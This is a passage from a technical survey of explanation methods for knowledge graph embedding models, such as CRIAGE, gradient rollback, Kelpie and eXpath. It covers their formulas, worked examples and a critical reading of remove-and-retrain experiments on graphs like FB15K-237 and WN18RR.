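Several of the methods come from research on attacks. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduces CRIAGE, which looks for the single triple whose deletion would change a prediction most. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that looks for deletions that would make a chosen prediction less plausible. The triple whose deletion damages a prediction most is also a natural explanation for it, so later researchers have used both methods as explainers. Bhardwaj and colleagues did the reverse, using instance attribution to choose attacks. *Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) describes Kelpie, a method intended mainly for explanation.

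The table shows where each method would look for an explanation of (France, located in, Europe).

| Method | Candidate triples | Vectors whose change it estimates | Triples in an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | Europe as object | Europe | 1 |
| Data Poisoning, direct version | France as subject | France | A number fixed in advance |
| Triple feature vectors | France or Europe in either position | None | 1 |
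| Gradient rollback | Any shared element | All three | Any number |
| Kelpie | France in either position, after filtering | France | Up to 4 |

Lonardi and colleagues argue that these limits are design choices and should not be part of the definition of an explanation. The usual definition of influence does not include them. For example, (Germany, neighbor of, Austria) shares no element with (France, located in, Europe), but it helps determine the vector for Germany. If the graph also contains (France, neighbor of, Germany), the vector for Germany affects the vector for France during training. Deleting the Austrian triple and retraining would therefore change the prediction slightly, but every method in the table excludes that triple.

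Zhang and colleagues use this kind of indirect influence for attacks that are harder to detect. They delete triples around a neighboring entity so that the effect spreads to the target. The effect weakens as it spreads, because an entity that appears in many triples barely moves when one of its neighbors does. Even with five times as many deletions, the indirect attacks did less damage than the direct ones. A distant triple is therefore unlikely to matter much by itself, but there are far more distant triples than close ones, and their effects could add up.

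A narrow search can also make explanations longer than necessary. Suppose three triples link France to Germany as a neighbor, ally and trading partner, and the model has learned from them to associate the two countries. A method that searches only triples containing France might have to delete all three to change the prediction, while deleting (Germany, located in, Europe) alone could have the same effect. Lonardi and colleagues make the same general point and suggest searching all triples connected to the subject by any path in the graph. This wider search is still a heuristic, because unconnected parts of a graph can use the same relations and so affect each other through the relation vectors.

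### CRIAGE

To explain a prediction $(s,r,o)$, CRIAGE estimates what would happen to its score if a triple $(s',r',o)$ with the same object were missing. The DistMult score is the dot product of $o$ with the vector $z$, which comes from multiplying $s$ and $r$ entry by entry. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that the deletion changes only the object vector. The change in the score is then $z^\top\Delta o$, and only $\Delta o$ remains to be found. They estimate it with the same kind of first-order expansion as in an influence function:

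$$\Delta o\;\approx\;-(1-\varphi)\,\bigl(H_o+\varphi(1-\varphi)\,z'z'^\top\bigr)^{-1}z'$$

Here $z'$ is the product of $s'$ and $r'$, $\varphi$ is the model's probability that the training triple is true, and $H_o$ is the Hessian for the object vector alone. The factor $1-\varphi$ measures how strongly training on the triple would still change the vector, so a triple the model is already sure of has almost no estimated influence.

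Restricting the Hessian to one vector greatly reduces computation. With vectors of length 100, $H_o$ has 10,000 entries, whereas a full Hessian for FB15K-237 would have about two trillion. The problem of fitting $o$ is also convex, because when all the other vectors are fixed, the score is linear in $o$ and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. This explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues find that $H_o$ is invertible in practice, although DistMult as a whole is not convex.

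The published formula for deletions appears to contain a mistake. It adds the curvature of the deleted triple to $H_o$, which already includes it. This would be correct for adding a triple, but for a deletion the term should be subtracted. In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the same mistake would mean dividing by 4, whereas the exact calculation divides by 2 and the ordinary influence function by 3. The error is small if many triples share the object.

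CRIAGE's assumption that the subject and relation vectors stay the same is a larger concern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the effect on these vectors negligible because the deleted triple is attached to the object. But (Germany, located in, Europe) has the same relation and object as (France, located in, Europe), so deleting the Germany triple directly affects the vector for "located in", an effect CRIAGE leaves out. In the original tests on two very small graphs, CRIAGE's rankings were still nearly as accurate as those of the full influence function.

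Searching only triples with the same object also excludes evidence that people would probably want to see. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria, and CRIAGE selects the triple that names Ferdinand Maria as Violante's father. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that a marriage between the two parents often accompanied such explanations. CRIAGE could never return the marriage triple, because it does not include the child.

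### Data Poisoning as an explainer

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on entities because relation vectors are hard to move. Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation, so a typical relation appears in a very large number of triples, and deleting a few of them makes little difference. The direct version of their method first finds the change in the subject vector that would lower the predicted score fastest:

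$$\delta=-\epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(s,r,o)}{\partial s}$$

The step size $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Each training triple $(s,r',o')$ with the same subject then receives the score

$$\eta=f(s,r',o')-\lambda\,f(s+\delta,r',o')$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that weights the second term. A high value means that the training triple fits the subject's present vector well but would fit the shifted vector badly. Such a triple helps to hold the vector in place, so it is a good one to delete.

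For example, let $s=(1,1)$, $r=(1,0.5)$ and $o=(1,1)$, which gives a DistMult score of 1.5. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $(1,0.5)$, so a step size of 0.4 moves the subject vector to $(0.6,0.8)$ and lowers the score to 1. Suppose two training triples have the same subject, and the entry-by-entry product of their relation and object vectors is $(2,0)$ for one and $(0,2)$ for the other. Both score 2 before the shift, and they score 1.2 and 1.6 after it. With $\lambda=1$, their values of $\eta$ are 0.8 and 0.4, so the method would delete the triple with $(2,0)$.

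In DistMult with $\lambda=1$, $\eta$ is always $\epsilon$ times the dot product of the two derivatives, here $(1,0.5)$ and either $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$. Data Poisoning then amounts to gradient similarity, computed from scores instead of losses and only for the subject vector. This makes it fast enough that Zhang and colleagues could choose the deletions for one prediction in about 0.13 seconds on a laptop.

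With $\lambda$ below 1, the method also favors triples that already have high scores. Zhang and colleagues reason that the more plausible a triple is to the model, the more it contributed to the subject's vector. CRIAGE's formula has nearly the opposite tendency, since its factor $1-\varphi$ shrinks the influence of plausible triples. Both can be wrong, because a triple can get the same high score for different reasons. The model may have memorized the triple, in which case deleting it could matter a lot, or many other triples may support the same conclusion, in which case deleting it would matter little.

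### Comparing triples by their feature vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues also use representation similarity, which explains a prediction by the training triple whose feature vector is most similar to the prediction's. In DistMult, the feature vector is the entry-by-entry product of the triple's embeddings, before the final sum. This method does not estimate any change in the embeddings.

The same idea gives a different kind of vector in TransE, which treats a relation as a shift from the subject to the object. TransE scores a triple by how close $s+r$ comes to $o$, and its feature vector is the negative of the error, $-(s+r-o)$. This vector is zero for a triple that fits perfectly, so for well-fitted triples the method compares small errors, which may have little to do with what the triples have in common.

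The choice of similarity measure can determine which triple becomes the explanation. The prediction in the previous example has the feature vector $(1,0.5)$. Suppose two training triples have the feature vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their dot products with the prediction's vector are 2.5 and 1, and their cosines are 1 and 0.89, so the first triple is more similar by both measures. But their Euclidean distances from it are 1.12 and 0.5, so a search for the nearest vector would return the second triple.

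Bhardwaj and colleagues search only triples that share an entity with the prediction. This is a substantial restriction when comparing feature vectors, because two triples can have similar vectors without sharing an entity. For example, the triple most similar to (France, located in, Europe) might be (Japan, located in, Asia), which is excluded because it shares only the relation.

A local search is easier to justify with gradient similarity, which they also test. If we ignore the corrupted copies, the gradients of two DistMult triples have a dot product of exactly zero unless the triples share an element, so the search can safely skip triples that share none. This no longer holds once the formula includes the inverse Hessian. The Hessian captures how the vectors depend on one another across the whole training set, so a triple several steps away can have nonzero influence.

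The attack papers also study how to add false triples. Even a search limited to triples with a given object has many candidates, roughly 4.5 million in YAGO3-10, a graph with about 123,000 entities and 37 relations. CRIAGE therefore searches for the most damaging vector first, then uses a trained network to convert it back into a subject and a relation. Bhardwaj and colleagues find the most influential existing triple and replace one of its entities with the most dissimilar one they can find. These additions show how easily someone could overturn a prediction, but they do not explain it, since the model made the prediction without them.

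### Gradient rollback

Lawrence and colleagues avoid estimating what a triple did to the vectors by recording it during training. Their method, gradient rollback, works as follows:

1. Before training, create a record for each training triple, with zeros for its subject, relation and object vectors.
2. Whenever training takes a step on a triple, add the resulting changes in the three vectors to its record.
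3. To explain a prediction, take each training triple that shares an element with it, and subtract the recorded changes from the final vectors that the prediction uses.
4. Recompute the prediction. The difference from the original is the estimated influence of the triple.

The estimate is $f(w)-f(w-\gamma)$, where $w$ is the final parameters and $\gamma$ is the recorded parameter changes from the training triple. Lawrence and colleagues trained on one triple at a time so that every change came from exactly one triple.

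The earlier prediction with $s=(1,1)$, $r=(1,0.5)$ and $o=(1,1)$ has a score of 1.5. One training triple moved $s$ by $(0.4,0)$ during training. Undoing this gives $s=(0.6,1)$ and a score of 1.1, so the estimated influence is 0.4. Another training triple moved $s$ by $(0,0.4)$. Undoing that gives $s=(1,0.6)$ and a score of 1.3, so the estimated influence is 0.2. The two triples moved the vector equally far, but the first has twice the estimated influence because the relation and object vectors give more weight to the first number in $s$.

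If a training triple shares several elements with the prediction, gradient rollback undoes the triple's changes to all of them at once. Suppose the triple that moved $s$ by $(0.4,0)$ also moved $r$ by $(0.5,0)$. Undoing only the change to $r$ would lower the score by 0.5. Undoing both changes lowers it by 0.7, from 1.5 to 0.8, rather than by the sum of the separate effects, 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Gradient rollback captures this interaction because it recomputes the score, whereas adding up gradients at the final parameters would miss it.

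The results also depend on whether one measures the change in the score or in the probability. Suppose the only competing answer has the object vector $(1,0)$ and a score of 1. The model then gives the predicted answer a probability of 62%. Undoing the update of $(0.4,0)$ lowers both scores by 0.4, so the probability remains 62%. Undoing $(0,0.4)$ lowers only the score of the predicted answer, and its probability falls to 57%. The triple with the larger influence on the score therefore has no influence on the probability. Lawrence and colleagues rank triples by the change in probability, which is closer to what a user would want to know. The same problem can affect Data Poisoning, because a shift in the subject vector changes the scores of all the possible answers. It does not arise in CRIAGE, where only the vector of the predicted object can change.

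Keeping the records takes little extra time but more memory than Lawrence and colleagues suggest. They describe the records as about the same size as the model, but for FB15K-237 with vectors of length 100, the records contain 81 million numbers and the model only about 1.5 million. The records are still small enough for an ordinary computer. On a graph of film ratings, gradient rollback took three minutes to find an explanation, compared with three hours for CRIAGE.

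Gradient rollback's main weakness is that it treats every other update as fixed. Suppose two triples teach the model the same thing about France. The model trains on one first, and the vector for France moves by 0.4. The second triple then has little left to teach and moves the vector by only 0.1, so gradient rollback gives most of the credit to the first. But without the first triple, the second would have caused a larger update, and the final vector might have been almost the same. If the model had trained on them in the opposite order, the second triple would have received most of the credit. TracIn has the same limitation, and MAGIC avoids it.

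### What the error theorem guarantees

Lawrence and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error of gradient rollback. The theorem concerns a quantity $f$ between 0 and 1, such as a probability. It requires that $f$ change at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters, and that the gradient of $f$ change at most $\beta$ times as fast. Training must consist of $T$ steps of plain stochastic gradient descent on $n$ triples, with a step size of at most $c/t$ at step $t$. If $w'$ stands for the parameters after training without the triple in question, then

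$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(w-\gamma)-f(w')\bigr|<\Lambda,\qquad
\Lambda=\frac{(cL^2)^{1-a}\;T^{a}}{a\,(n-1)},\qquad a=\frac{\beta c}{1+\beta c}$$

The limit $\Lambda$ becomes smaller with more training triples and larger with longer training. It comes from earlier research on the stability of gradient descent, meaning how much a model can change when its training data change slightly. Lawrence and colleagues first adapt that result to the removal of one triple:

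$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(w)-f(w')\bigr|\le\Lambda$$

The left side of this second inequality is the average size of the true influence, which is also the average error from always guessing that a removal changes nothing. This guess requires no records and gives the user no information, yet it has essentially the same guarantee as gradient rollback.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta c$ and $cL^2$ both equal 1 and that $n$ and $T$ are both 270,000, which corresponds to one pass through FB15K-237. The limit is then about 0.0038. If removing a certain triple would lower the probability of the prediction by 0.002 on average, an estimate of zero is wrong by 0.002, and an estimate that the removal would *raise* the probability by 0.001 is wrong by 0.003. Both errors are within the limit, even though the second estimate has the wrong sign. No true influence can exceed the limit on average, so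 the theorem allows errors as large as the largest influence it permits.

In the proof, undoing a triple's own updates removes one term from the calculation at each step. This gives gradient rollback a slightly smaller upper limit than the trivial guess on how far the parameters can be from those of the retrained model. But both limits describe worst cases, so they do not establish that gradient rollback's actual error is smaller.

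Lawrence and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that more stable models should be easier to explain. If no DistMult vector is longer than $C$, then $L$ is at most $2C^2$ and $\beta$ at most $4C$ for the score, so shorter vectors reduce the limit. They did find closer agreement with retraining when they restricted the length of the vectors. The theorem alone cannot explain this improvement, because the restriction also lowers the limit for the guess of zero. The experiments also used Adam, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent. Only retraining can therefore show whether gradient rollback is informative.

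### Kelpie and the two kinds of explanation

CRIAGE and Data Poisoning score triples one at a time, so their scores do not account for the combined effect of several triples. Kelpie searches for sets of triples, and Rossi and colleagues define two kinds of set that can count as an explanation.

A **necessary explanation** is the smallest set of training triples that contain the subject and, when removed, change the model's top answer after retraining from scratch. Suppose a model predicts that Barack Obama's nationality is USA. The triples (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) and (Barack Obama, president of, USA) together form a necessary explanation if removing both and retraining changes this answer, but removing only one does not.

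A **sufficient explanation** is the smallest set of training triples containing the subject that can transfer the prediction to other entities. To test a set, one picks random entities for which the model gives a different answer, adds copies of the triples with each new entity in place of the original subject, and retrains. If adding (Édith Piaf, president of, USA) makes the model predict USA as the French singer's nationality, then the presidency triple is sufficient for Piaf, and Rossi and colleagues call her "converted".

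The two definitions differ when triples are redundant. If Obama's birthplace and his presidency would each be enough for the prediction, either triple alone is a sufficient explanation, but a necessary explanation must include both. Necessary explanations therefore tend to be longer. However, a triple given as a sufficient explanation may have made no difference to the original prediction. Removing the presidency triple might leave Obama's predicted nationality unchanged, even though adding it changed Piaf's.

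Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation differently, as a small set of triples whose removal worsens the rank of the answer as much as possible. These two goals conflict, since removing more triples usually does more damage. For example, if removing one triple moves the answer from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing a different set of two moves it to rank 31, neither explanation is both shorter and more damaging. Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting length and effect together instead of choosing a single best explanation. Rossi and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring only that the top answer change.

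Testing either definition exactly would require retraining for every possible set. Kelpie uses three steps to reduce the work.

Kelpie first filters the triples that contain the subject by how close the other entity is to the predicted answer in the graph. For Obama's nationality, the presidency triple has a distance of 0 because it contains USA. His birthplace has a distance of 1 because Honolulu is located in the USA. The triple (Bill Gates, supported, Barack Obama) has a distance of 2 because the path from Gates to the USA goes through Seattle. Kelpie keeps the closest triples, usually 10, 20 or 30.

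Next, it builds candidate explanations from the remaining triples, starting with single triples and then trying larger sets. It stops when it finds a set whose estimated effect is above a chosen threshold, or when further search seems unpromising. The filter is needed because 20 triples can form 6,195 sets of up to four, while the 500 triples of a larger entity could form more than 2.5 billion.

To estimate the effect of a set of triples, Kelpie learns a new vector for the subject while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Rossi and colleagues call this post-training and call the new version of the entity a mimic. For a necessary explanation, Kelpie trains two mimics of Obama from random starting values, one on all of Obama's triples and the other on all except the candidate set. If the model ranks USA much lower for the second mimic than for the first, the set was probably important. Comparing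 two mimics, rather than a mimic and the original Obama, helps separate the effect of removing the triples from the effect of relearning the vector. For a sufficient explanation, Kelpie does the same with another entity, such as Piaf, but adds triples instead of removing them.

Post-training requires far less computation than full retraining because it adjusts a single vector using only the triples that contain one entity. But the other vectors stay fixed and still reflect the deleted triples, so the estimate can miss part of those triples' influence. For example, the vectors for USA and "president of" were trained on (Barack Obama, president of, USA), and they do not change when Kelpie withholds that triple from the mimic. CRIAGE lets the object vector change but keeps the subject vector fixed, so it can miss a triple's influence on the subject vector.

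The filter introduces another bias because it depends only on the structure of the graph, not on the model. Triples on short paths to the answer are often ones a person would consider relevant, so the filter makes plausible explanations more likely. If the model relied on a triple with no obvious connection to the answer, Kelpie might discard that triple before estimating its effect.

### One step of a path

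Lonardi and colleagues object that Kelpie's sufficient explanations are not sufficient in the ordinary sense. In their example, a small graph states that Paris is located in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Together, these three triples are enough to conclude that Paris is a city in Europe. But Kelpie has to replace Paris with another entity, so it can only use triples that contain Paris. It returns (Paris, located in, Île-de-France) and leaves out the other two.

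The single triple can still pass Kelpie's test. Adding (Tokyo, located in, Île-de-France) to the graph may well lead the model to place Tokyo in Europe, but only because the rest of the graph still includes the facts that Île-de-France is in France and France is in Europe. A reader who saw only the first step would need to already know the other two, which is easy for Paris but could be impossible for a chain of proteins in a biomedical graph.

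Kelpie's definition is defensible if the question is what distinguishes Paris from entities that the model does not place in Europe. The location of France is part of the background for every entity, while Paris is linked to Île-de-France and Tokyo is not. The explanation is then reasonable, but "sufficient" means sufficient given the rest of the graph. The random choice of entities also matters. Rossi and colleagues use ten for each prediction, less than 0.1% of the entities in FB15K-237, and Lonardi and colleagues recommend using more.

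Under a stricter definition, a new model trained only on the explanation must still make the same prediction. This is almost impossible to test with embedding models, because three triples are too few to learn meaningful vectors from. Lonardi and colleagues describe an alternative that trains a graph neural network to imitate the original model, then retrains it only in the area around the prediction, keeping the more distant vectors fixed. This method can return whole paths as explanations. But the fixed vectors come from training on the full graph, so the explanation still depends on triples that it does not include.

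## Removing facts and retraining knowledge graph models

The most direct evidence about an explanation comes from a remove-and-retrain test. For knowledge graphs, the procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the full graph and select some of its predictions.
2. Apply an explanation method, which names one or more training triples for each prediction.
3. Delete these triples and train a new model from scratch with the same settings.
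4. Compare the probability or rank of each predicted answer in the two models.

If an answer drops a long way in rank after retraining, the deleted triples probably mattered, but chance in training can also make answers drop. A second model trained on exactly the same graph would rank some answers differently. Most researchers also select predictions that the first model ranked first, which can only stay in place or fall. Some of these came first by luck and will lose their position in almost any new training run.

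Deleting randomly chosen triples and retraining gives a baseline that shows how much of the drop comes from these causes. Without it, the size of a drop is hard to interpret. The random triples should ideally come from the same part of the graph as the explanation, since almost any triple about France is more likely to affect a prediction about France than a triple about an unrelated film.

To save computation, many researchers delete the explanations of all the selected predictions at once and train only one new model. Deleting one prediction's explanation may then affect another prediction. Sun, Shi and Tong (2024) argue in *eXpath* that this is rarely a problem if the predictions are few and involve different entities.

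### Gradient rollback against random neighbors

Lawrence and colleagues retrained separately for each prediction, which is cleaner but takes more computation. In their 2020 experiments on FB15K-237, they took 100 random test queries and explained the model's top answer to each, whether or not it was correct. They deleted either the triples that gradient rollback ranked highest or the same number of random triples that shared an element with the prediction. The table shows how often the probability of the answer fell and how often a different answer became the top answer.

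| Model and number of triples deleted | Probability fell: gradient rollback | Probability fell: random | Top answer changed: gradient rollback | Top answer changed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, 1 | 77% | 59% | 38% | 35% |
| DistMult, 10 | 82% | 67% | 58% | 45% |
| DistMult, all with positive influence | 96% | 83% | 85% | 59% |
| ComplEx, 1 | 80% | 72% | 65% | 69% |
| ComplEx, 10 | 88% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
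| ComplEx, all with positive influence | 99% | 91% | 91% | 79% |

(ComplEx is a relative of DistMult that uses complex numbers, which lets it distinguish the subject of a triple from the object.)

With 100 predictions, the standard error of the difference between two of these percentages is roughly 6 or 7 points. When only one triple is deleted, gradient rollback therefore clearly beats random deletion in just one of the four comparisons, on DistMult (77% against 59%). The other three differences, including the one in favor of random deletion, could easily be due to chance. The percentages also count every fall in probability equally, whatever its size.

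The results for longer explanations are stronger. With DistMult, the tests of all triples with positive estimated influence removed about 2,900 triples each on average, more than half of those that shared an element with the prediction. Removing that many at random lowered the probability in 83% of cases and changed the top answer in 59%. Removing only the ten that gradient rollback ranked highest had almost the same effect (82% and 58%). The method evidently finds triples that matter, even if removing its top-ranked triple is often no better than removing a random neighbor at changing the answer.

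In the random baseline, deleting one of some 270,000 triples in FB15K-237 changed ComplEx's top answer in 69% of cases. A single random triple can't plausibly have that much influence so often, so most of these changes must come from unstable training. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the model is less stable on this graph than on the others they used. Their setup may have contributed, because they trained for only one pass through the graph to limit the computation needed for retraining. They did fix the random seeds and reuse the same corrupted triples, but they ran each experiment only once, and a fixed seed does not necessarily keep the training order the same once the list is one triple shorter.

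The differences were larger on Nations, a very small graph of relations between countries. With DistMult, removing the fact that gradient rollback ranked first lowered the prediction's probability in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for a random neighbor. It changed the top answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for a random neighbor.

Nations was also small enough for a comparison with CRIAGE, using a version of DistMult trained with a loss that CRIAGE can handle. After one deletion, the probability fell in 91% of cases with CRIAGE and 92% with gradient rollback, but the top answer changed in only 16% with CRIAGE and 27% with gradient rollback. CRIAGE searches only triples with the same object as the prediction. When Lawrence and colleagues imposed the same limit on gradient rollback, it still changed 25% of the top answers, so most of its advantage came from choosing better among the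 same candidates.

Another experiment deleted facts and compared the probabilities that gradient rollback predicted with those after actual retraining. The two correlated strongly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If most deletions change the probability only slightly, a method that always predicted "no change" would also get a high correlation. The same objection applies to the closer agreement that Lawrence and colleagues found when they restricted the length of the vectors. If the restriction makes the model more stable, predicting no change also becomes more accurate. Correlating predicted changes with actual changes would have been more informative.

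### One deletion per prediction

In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared more methods on four models and two graphs. Besides FB15K-237, they used WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings from the lexical database WordNet. They selected 100 test triples that the original model ranked first, except for TransE on WN18RR, which had only 15. For each test triple, each method deleted one training triple that contained the test triple's subject or object. Every method chose from this same pool, including methods that normally search a smaller or larger one.

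The table gives the MRR after retraining for two of the models. The MRR starts at 1.00, so a lower number means a more damaging deletion.

| Triple deleted | DistMult, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15K-237 | ConvE, FB15K-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Random, containing the subject or object | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Gradient rollback | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
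| Data Poisoning | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | Failed | 0.62 | Failed |
| Representation similarity (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On WN18RR, the random deletions did little damage, so the large effects of the similarity methods and the influence function must come mainly from the triples they chose. On FB15K-237, random deletions did most of the damage that the best method did. Deleting a hundred random triples, less than 0.04% of the training set, and retraining lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, while the best method lowered it to 0.56. The paper reports the best method's result as a 44% reduction, which is accurate but misleading because deleting a random triple from the same pool achieves 34%.

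Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to their density. An entity appears in about 4 training triples on average in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15K-237, so a typical fact in FB15K-237 has many more neighbors that could support it. They suspect that predictions there depend on groups of triples, and a test that deletes only one triple cannot detect this dependence.

The simple methods did as well as the influence function, except that representation similarity failed for ConvE on WN18RR. They were also much faster. For DistMult on FB15K-237, the influence function took about 79 minutes to choose all 100 triples, gradient similarity just over two minutes, and representation similarity a fraction of a second. The results have no error margins, so the small differences on FB15K-237, such as 0.56 against 0.60, are weak evidence. A more exact influence function might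 also have done better, because this one used damping and a sampled approximation of the inverse Hessian.

Representation similarity may succeed on WN18RR because many WordNet relations are symmetric and the graph often includes both directions. For example, the prediction to be explained might be that "write" is a derivationally related form of "writer", when the graph already contains the reverse. DistMult ignores order, so it gives both triples the same feature vector. Their cosine is 1, the highest possible, and the method will always choose the reversed triple or one that ties with it. This would also fit the method's failure on ConvE, whose feature vectors do depend on order. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead attribute that failure to ConvE's feature vectors coming from a deeper network. If the model did learn from the reversed triple, the explanation is faithful but tells the user very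 little.

TransE cannot represent symmetric relations well, and the 15 WN18RR predictions it ranked first mostly involved hierarchical relations, such as *has part*. For 13 of the 15, representation similarity selected a triple with the same relation as the prediction. If the prediction was that *s* has *o* as a part, the selected triple typically had *s* as a part of something larger. Deleting the selected triples lowered the MRR to 0.56, compared with 0.82 for deleting random neighbors.

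CRIAGE failed on ConvE because the Hessian it needed was not invertible, although its developers had found it invertible in practice. On DistMult, it did better than random deletion but far worse than the similarity methods on WN18RR. The loss differed from the one CRIAGE assumes, but this does not fully explain the gap. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with the matching loss, CRIAGE still did much worse than representation similarity, with an MRR of 0.67 compared with 0.12.

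In the table, deleting the triples chosen by gradient rollback never did more damage than deleting a random neighbor, and on WN18RR it did much less. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two reasons. The first, that the method ignores the prediction it is explaining, does not match the published algorithm, which recomputes the prediction's probability for every candidate. The second, which is more convincing, is that gradient rollback must track which triple caused each update, and this is only clear when the model trains on one triple at a time.

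On FB15K-237, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only ranks, and Lawrence and colleagues had also found almost no advantage in rank for a single deletion. In the 2021 experiments with DistMult, 55% of the answers kept first place after gradient rollback's deletions and 52% after random ones. With ComplEx, both figures were 51%. The clear advantage in the earlier paper was in how often the probability fell, which can happen without changing the rank. The poor result on WN18RR remains a discrepancy.

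### Explanations from rules

The AnyBURL explainer, which Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt introduced in 2022, explains predictions without using the embedding model. AnyBURL is a program that learns logical rules from paths in a graph. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, the triples (Alice, lives in, Netherlands) and (Netherlands, language is, Dutch) lead to a rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. The rule's confidence is the share of cases in which its conclusion is true. To explain a prediction, the program finds rules that would produce it, picks the one with the highest confidence, and returns a triple that rule relies on, such as (Alice, lives in, Netherlands).

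Sun and colleagues also use rules in their method, eXpath, but combine several for each prediction. It first finds paths of up to three steps between the subject and the object and keeps only the sequence of relations. It discards sequences that seem unimportant to the embedding model, which it checks by relearning the vectors of the two entities without the relevant triples, much as Kelpie does. Next, it turns the remaining sequences into rules and adds a simpler kind of rule based on shared properties, for example that films in Japanese tend to come from Japan. Finally, it scores each triple $t$ by the rules that use it:

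$$\text{score}(t)=1-\prod_{\phi}\bigl(1-c_\phi\,w_{t,\phi}\bigr)$$

Here $c_\phi$ is the confidence of rule $\phi$, reduced if the rule has few supporting cases, and $w_{t,\phi}$ measures how important the triple is within the rule, from 0 to 1. The score is high if a triple is used in one very reliable rule or in several moderately reliable ones.

One of the paper's examples is the prediction that the animated film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. Four rules point to the triple that gives the film's language as Japanese, with confidences of 0.669, 0.311, 0.194 and 0.122. If all the weights are 1, the score is 1 − 0.331 × 0.689 × 0.806 × 0.878, or about 0.84. (The paper gives a figure above 0.9, which these four rules cannot reach.) Removing the triple and retraining lowered the reciprocal rank by 73%. The rule-based competitor chose the fact that the film is an anime, based on a single rule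 with a confidence of 0.846. Removing that fact had no effect.

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on twelve combinations of three models (ComplEx, ConvE and TransE) and four graphs. For each combination, they took 100 predictions on which the model did well, deleted the explanations, retrained the model, and averaged the results of five runs. They compared their method with others, including the AnyBURL explainer, apparently under the name KGEAttack. The table gives the average fall in MRR relative to its original value. CRIAGE did not apply to TransE, so its average covers only eight combinations.

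| Method | Triples deleted per prediction | Average fall in MRR |
|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 1 | 8.5% |
| Kelpie | 1 | 37.6% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 45.0% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 49.2% |
| eXpath | 1 | 49.4% |
| Kelpie | Up to 4 | 59.0% |
| eXpath | Up to 4 | 66.3% |

Removing single triples chosen by the AnyBURL explainer damaged predictions more on average than removing those chosen by Kelpie or Data Poisoning, although both of those methods examine the embeddings. This casts doubt on using the test to measure faithfulness to a particular model. The explainer bases its choices on the graph, so it could give the same explanation for two models that make the same prediction for different reasons. It can still score well because deleting a triple changes the data used to train the new model, and a method can identify which facts support a conclusion without any information about the old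 model. A high score in a remove-and-retrain test therefore shows that the triples mattered to the outcome of training, but not that the method identified how the model represents or uses them.

Results also differed between graphs, which the average does not show. Single deletions worked best on the sparser WordNet graphs. On FB15K-237, the AnyBURL explainer lowered the MRR of ComplEx by only 17.2%, compared with 23.8% for Kelpie, and eXpath's advantage over the AnyBURL explainer was larger than on the other graphs.

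Another example shows why single deletions often fail. ComplEx predicted that Jonathan Pryce acted in *At World's End*, one of the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. The AnyBURL explainer selected the triple that names *Dead Man's Chest* as its prequel. Kelpie, limited to one triple, selected the inverse, which names *At World's End* as the sequel of *Dead Man's Chest*. Deleting either triple had no effect, and Sun and colleagues point out that the other one remains in the graph. Deleting four triples lowered the reciprocal rank by 58% when Kelpie chose them and by almost 100% when eXpath did. eXpath's four included several triples about Pryce's roles in the earlier films.

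Sun and colleagues also tested whether eXpath finds better explanations when it can choose from more triples. With one deletion, it lowered the MRR by 47.9% on average when it could choose any triple containing the subject or the object, and by 49.0% when it could choose only triples containing the subject. A perfect method could never do worse with more candidates, because it could still pick the same triple as before, but eXpath's scoring formula sometimes preferred a less important triple containing the object. For TransE on WN18RR, choosing only from the object's triples raised the MRR by 5.9% instead of lowering it. A larger search space therefore improves explanations only if the method can estimate influence well enough to choose among the added triples.

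All of these methods search close to the prediction in the graph. ExamplE, a 2022 method by Janik and Costabello, instead selects influential examples by their position in the embedding space, even if they have no link to the prediction. Sun and colleagues describe ExamplE but do not include it in their comparison.

Some of the highest figures in the eXpath paper call for caution because they come from combining two methods. For each prediction, Sun and colleagues retrained once for each method's explanation and kept the one that did more damage to the prediction. If two methods each succeed on a random half of the predictions, choosing the better result each time gives a success rate of 75%, although neither method has improved. The combination of Kelpie and eXpath, which lowered the MRR by 70.9%, has the same advantage over each method alone. It may still be useful to someone who can retrain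 twice for every explanation.

The comparison did not include random deletion. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that ranks from TransE fluctuate even without deletion, so they average over five runs. Averaging makes the results more precise but does not correct for selecting predictions on which the original model happened to do well.

### Fifty predictions from ComplEx

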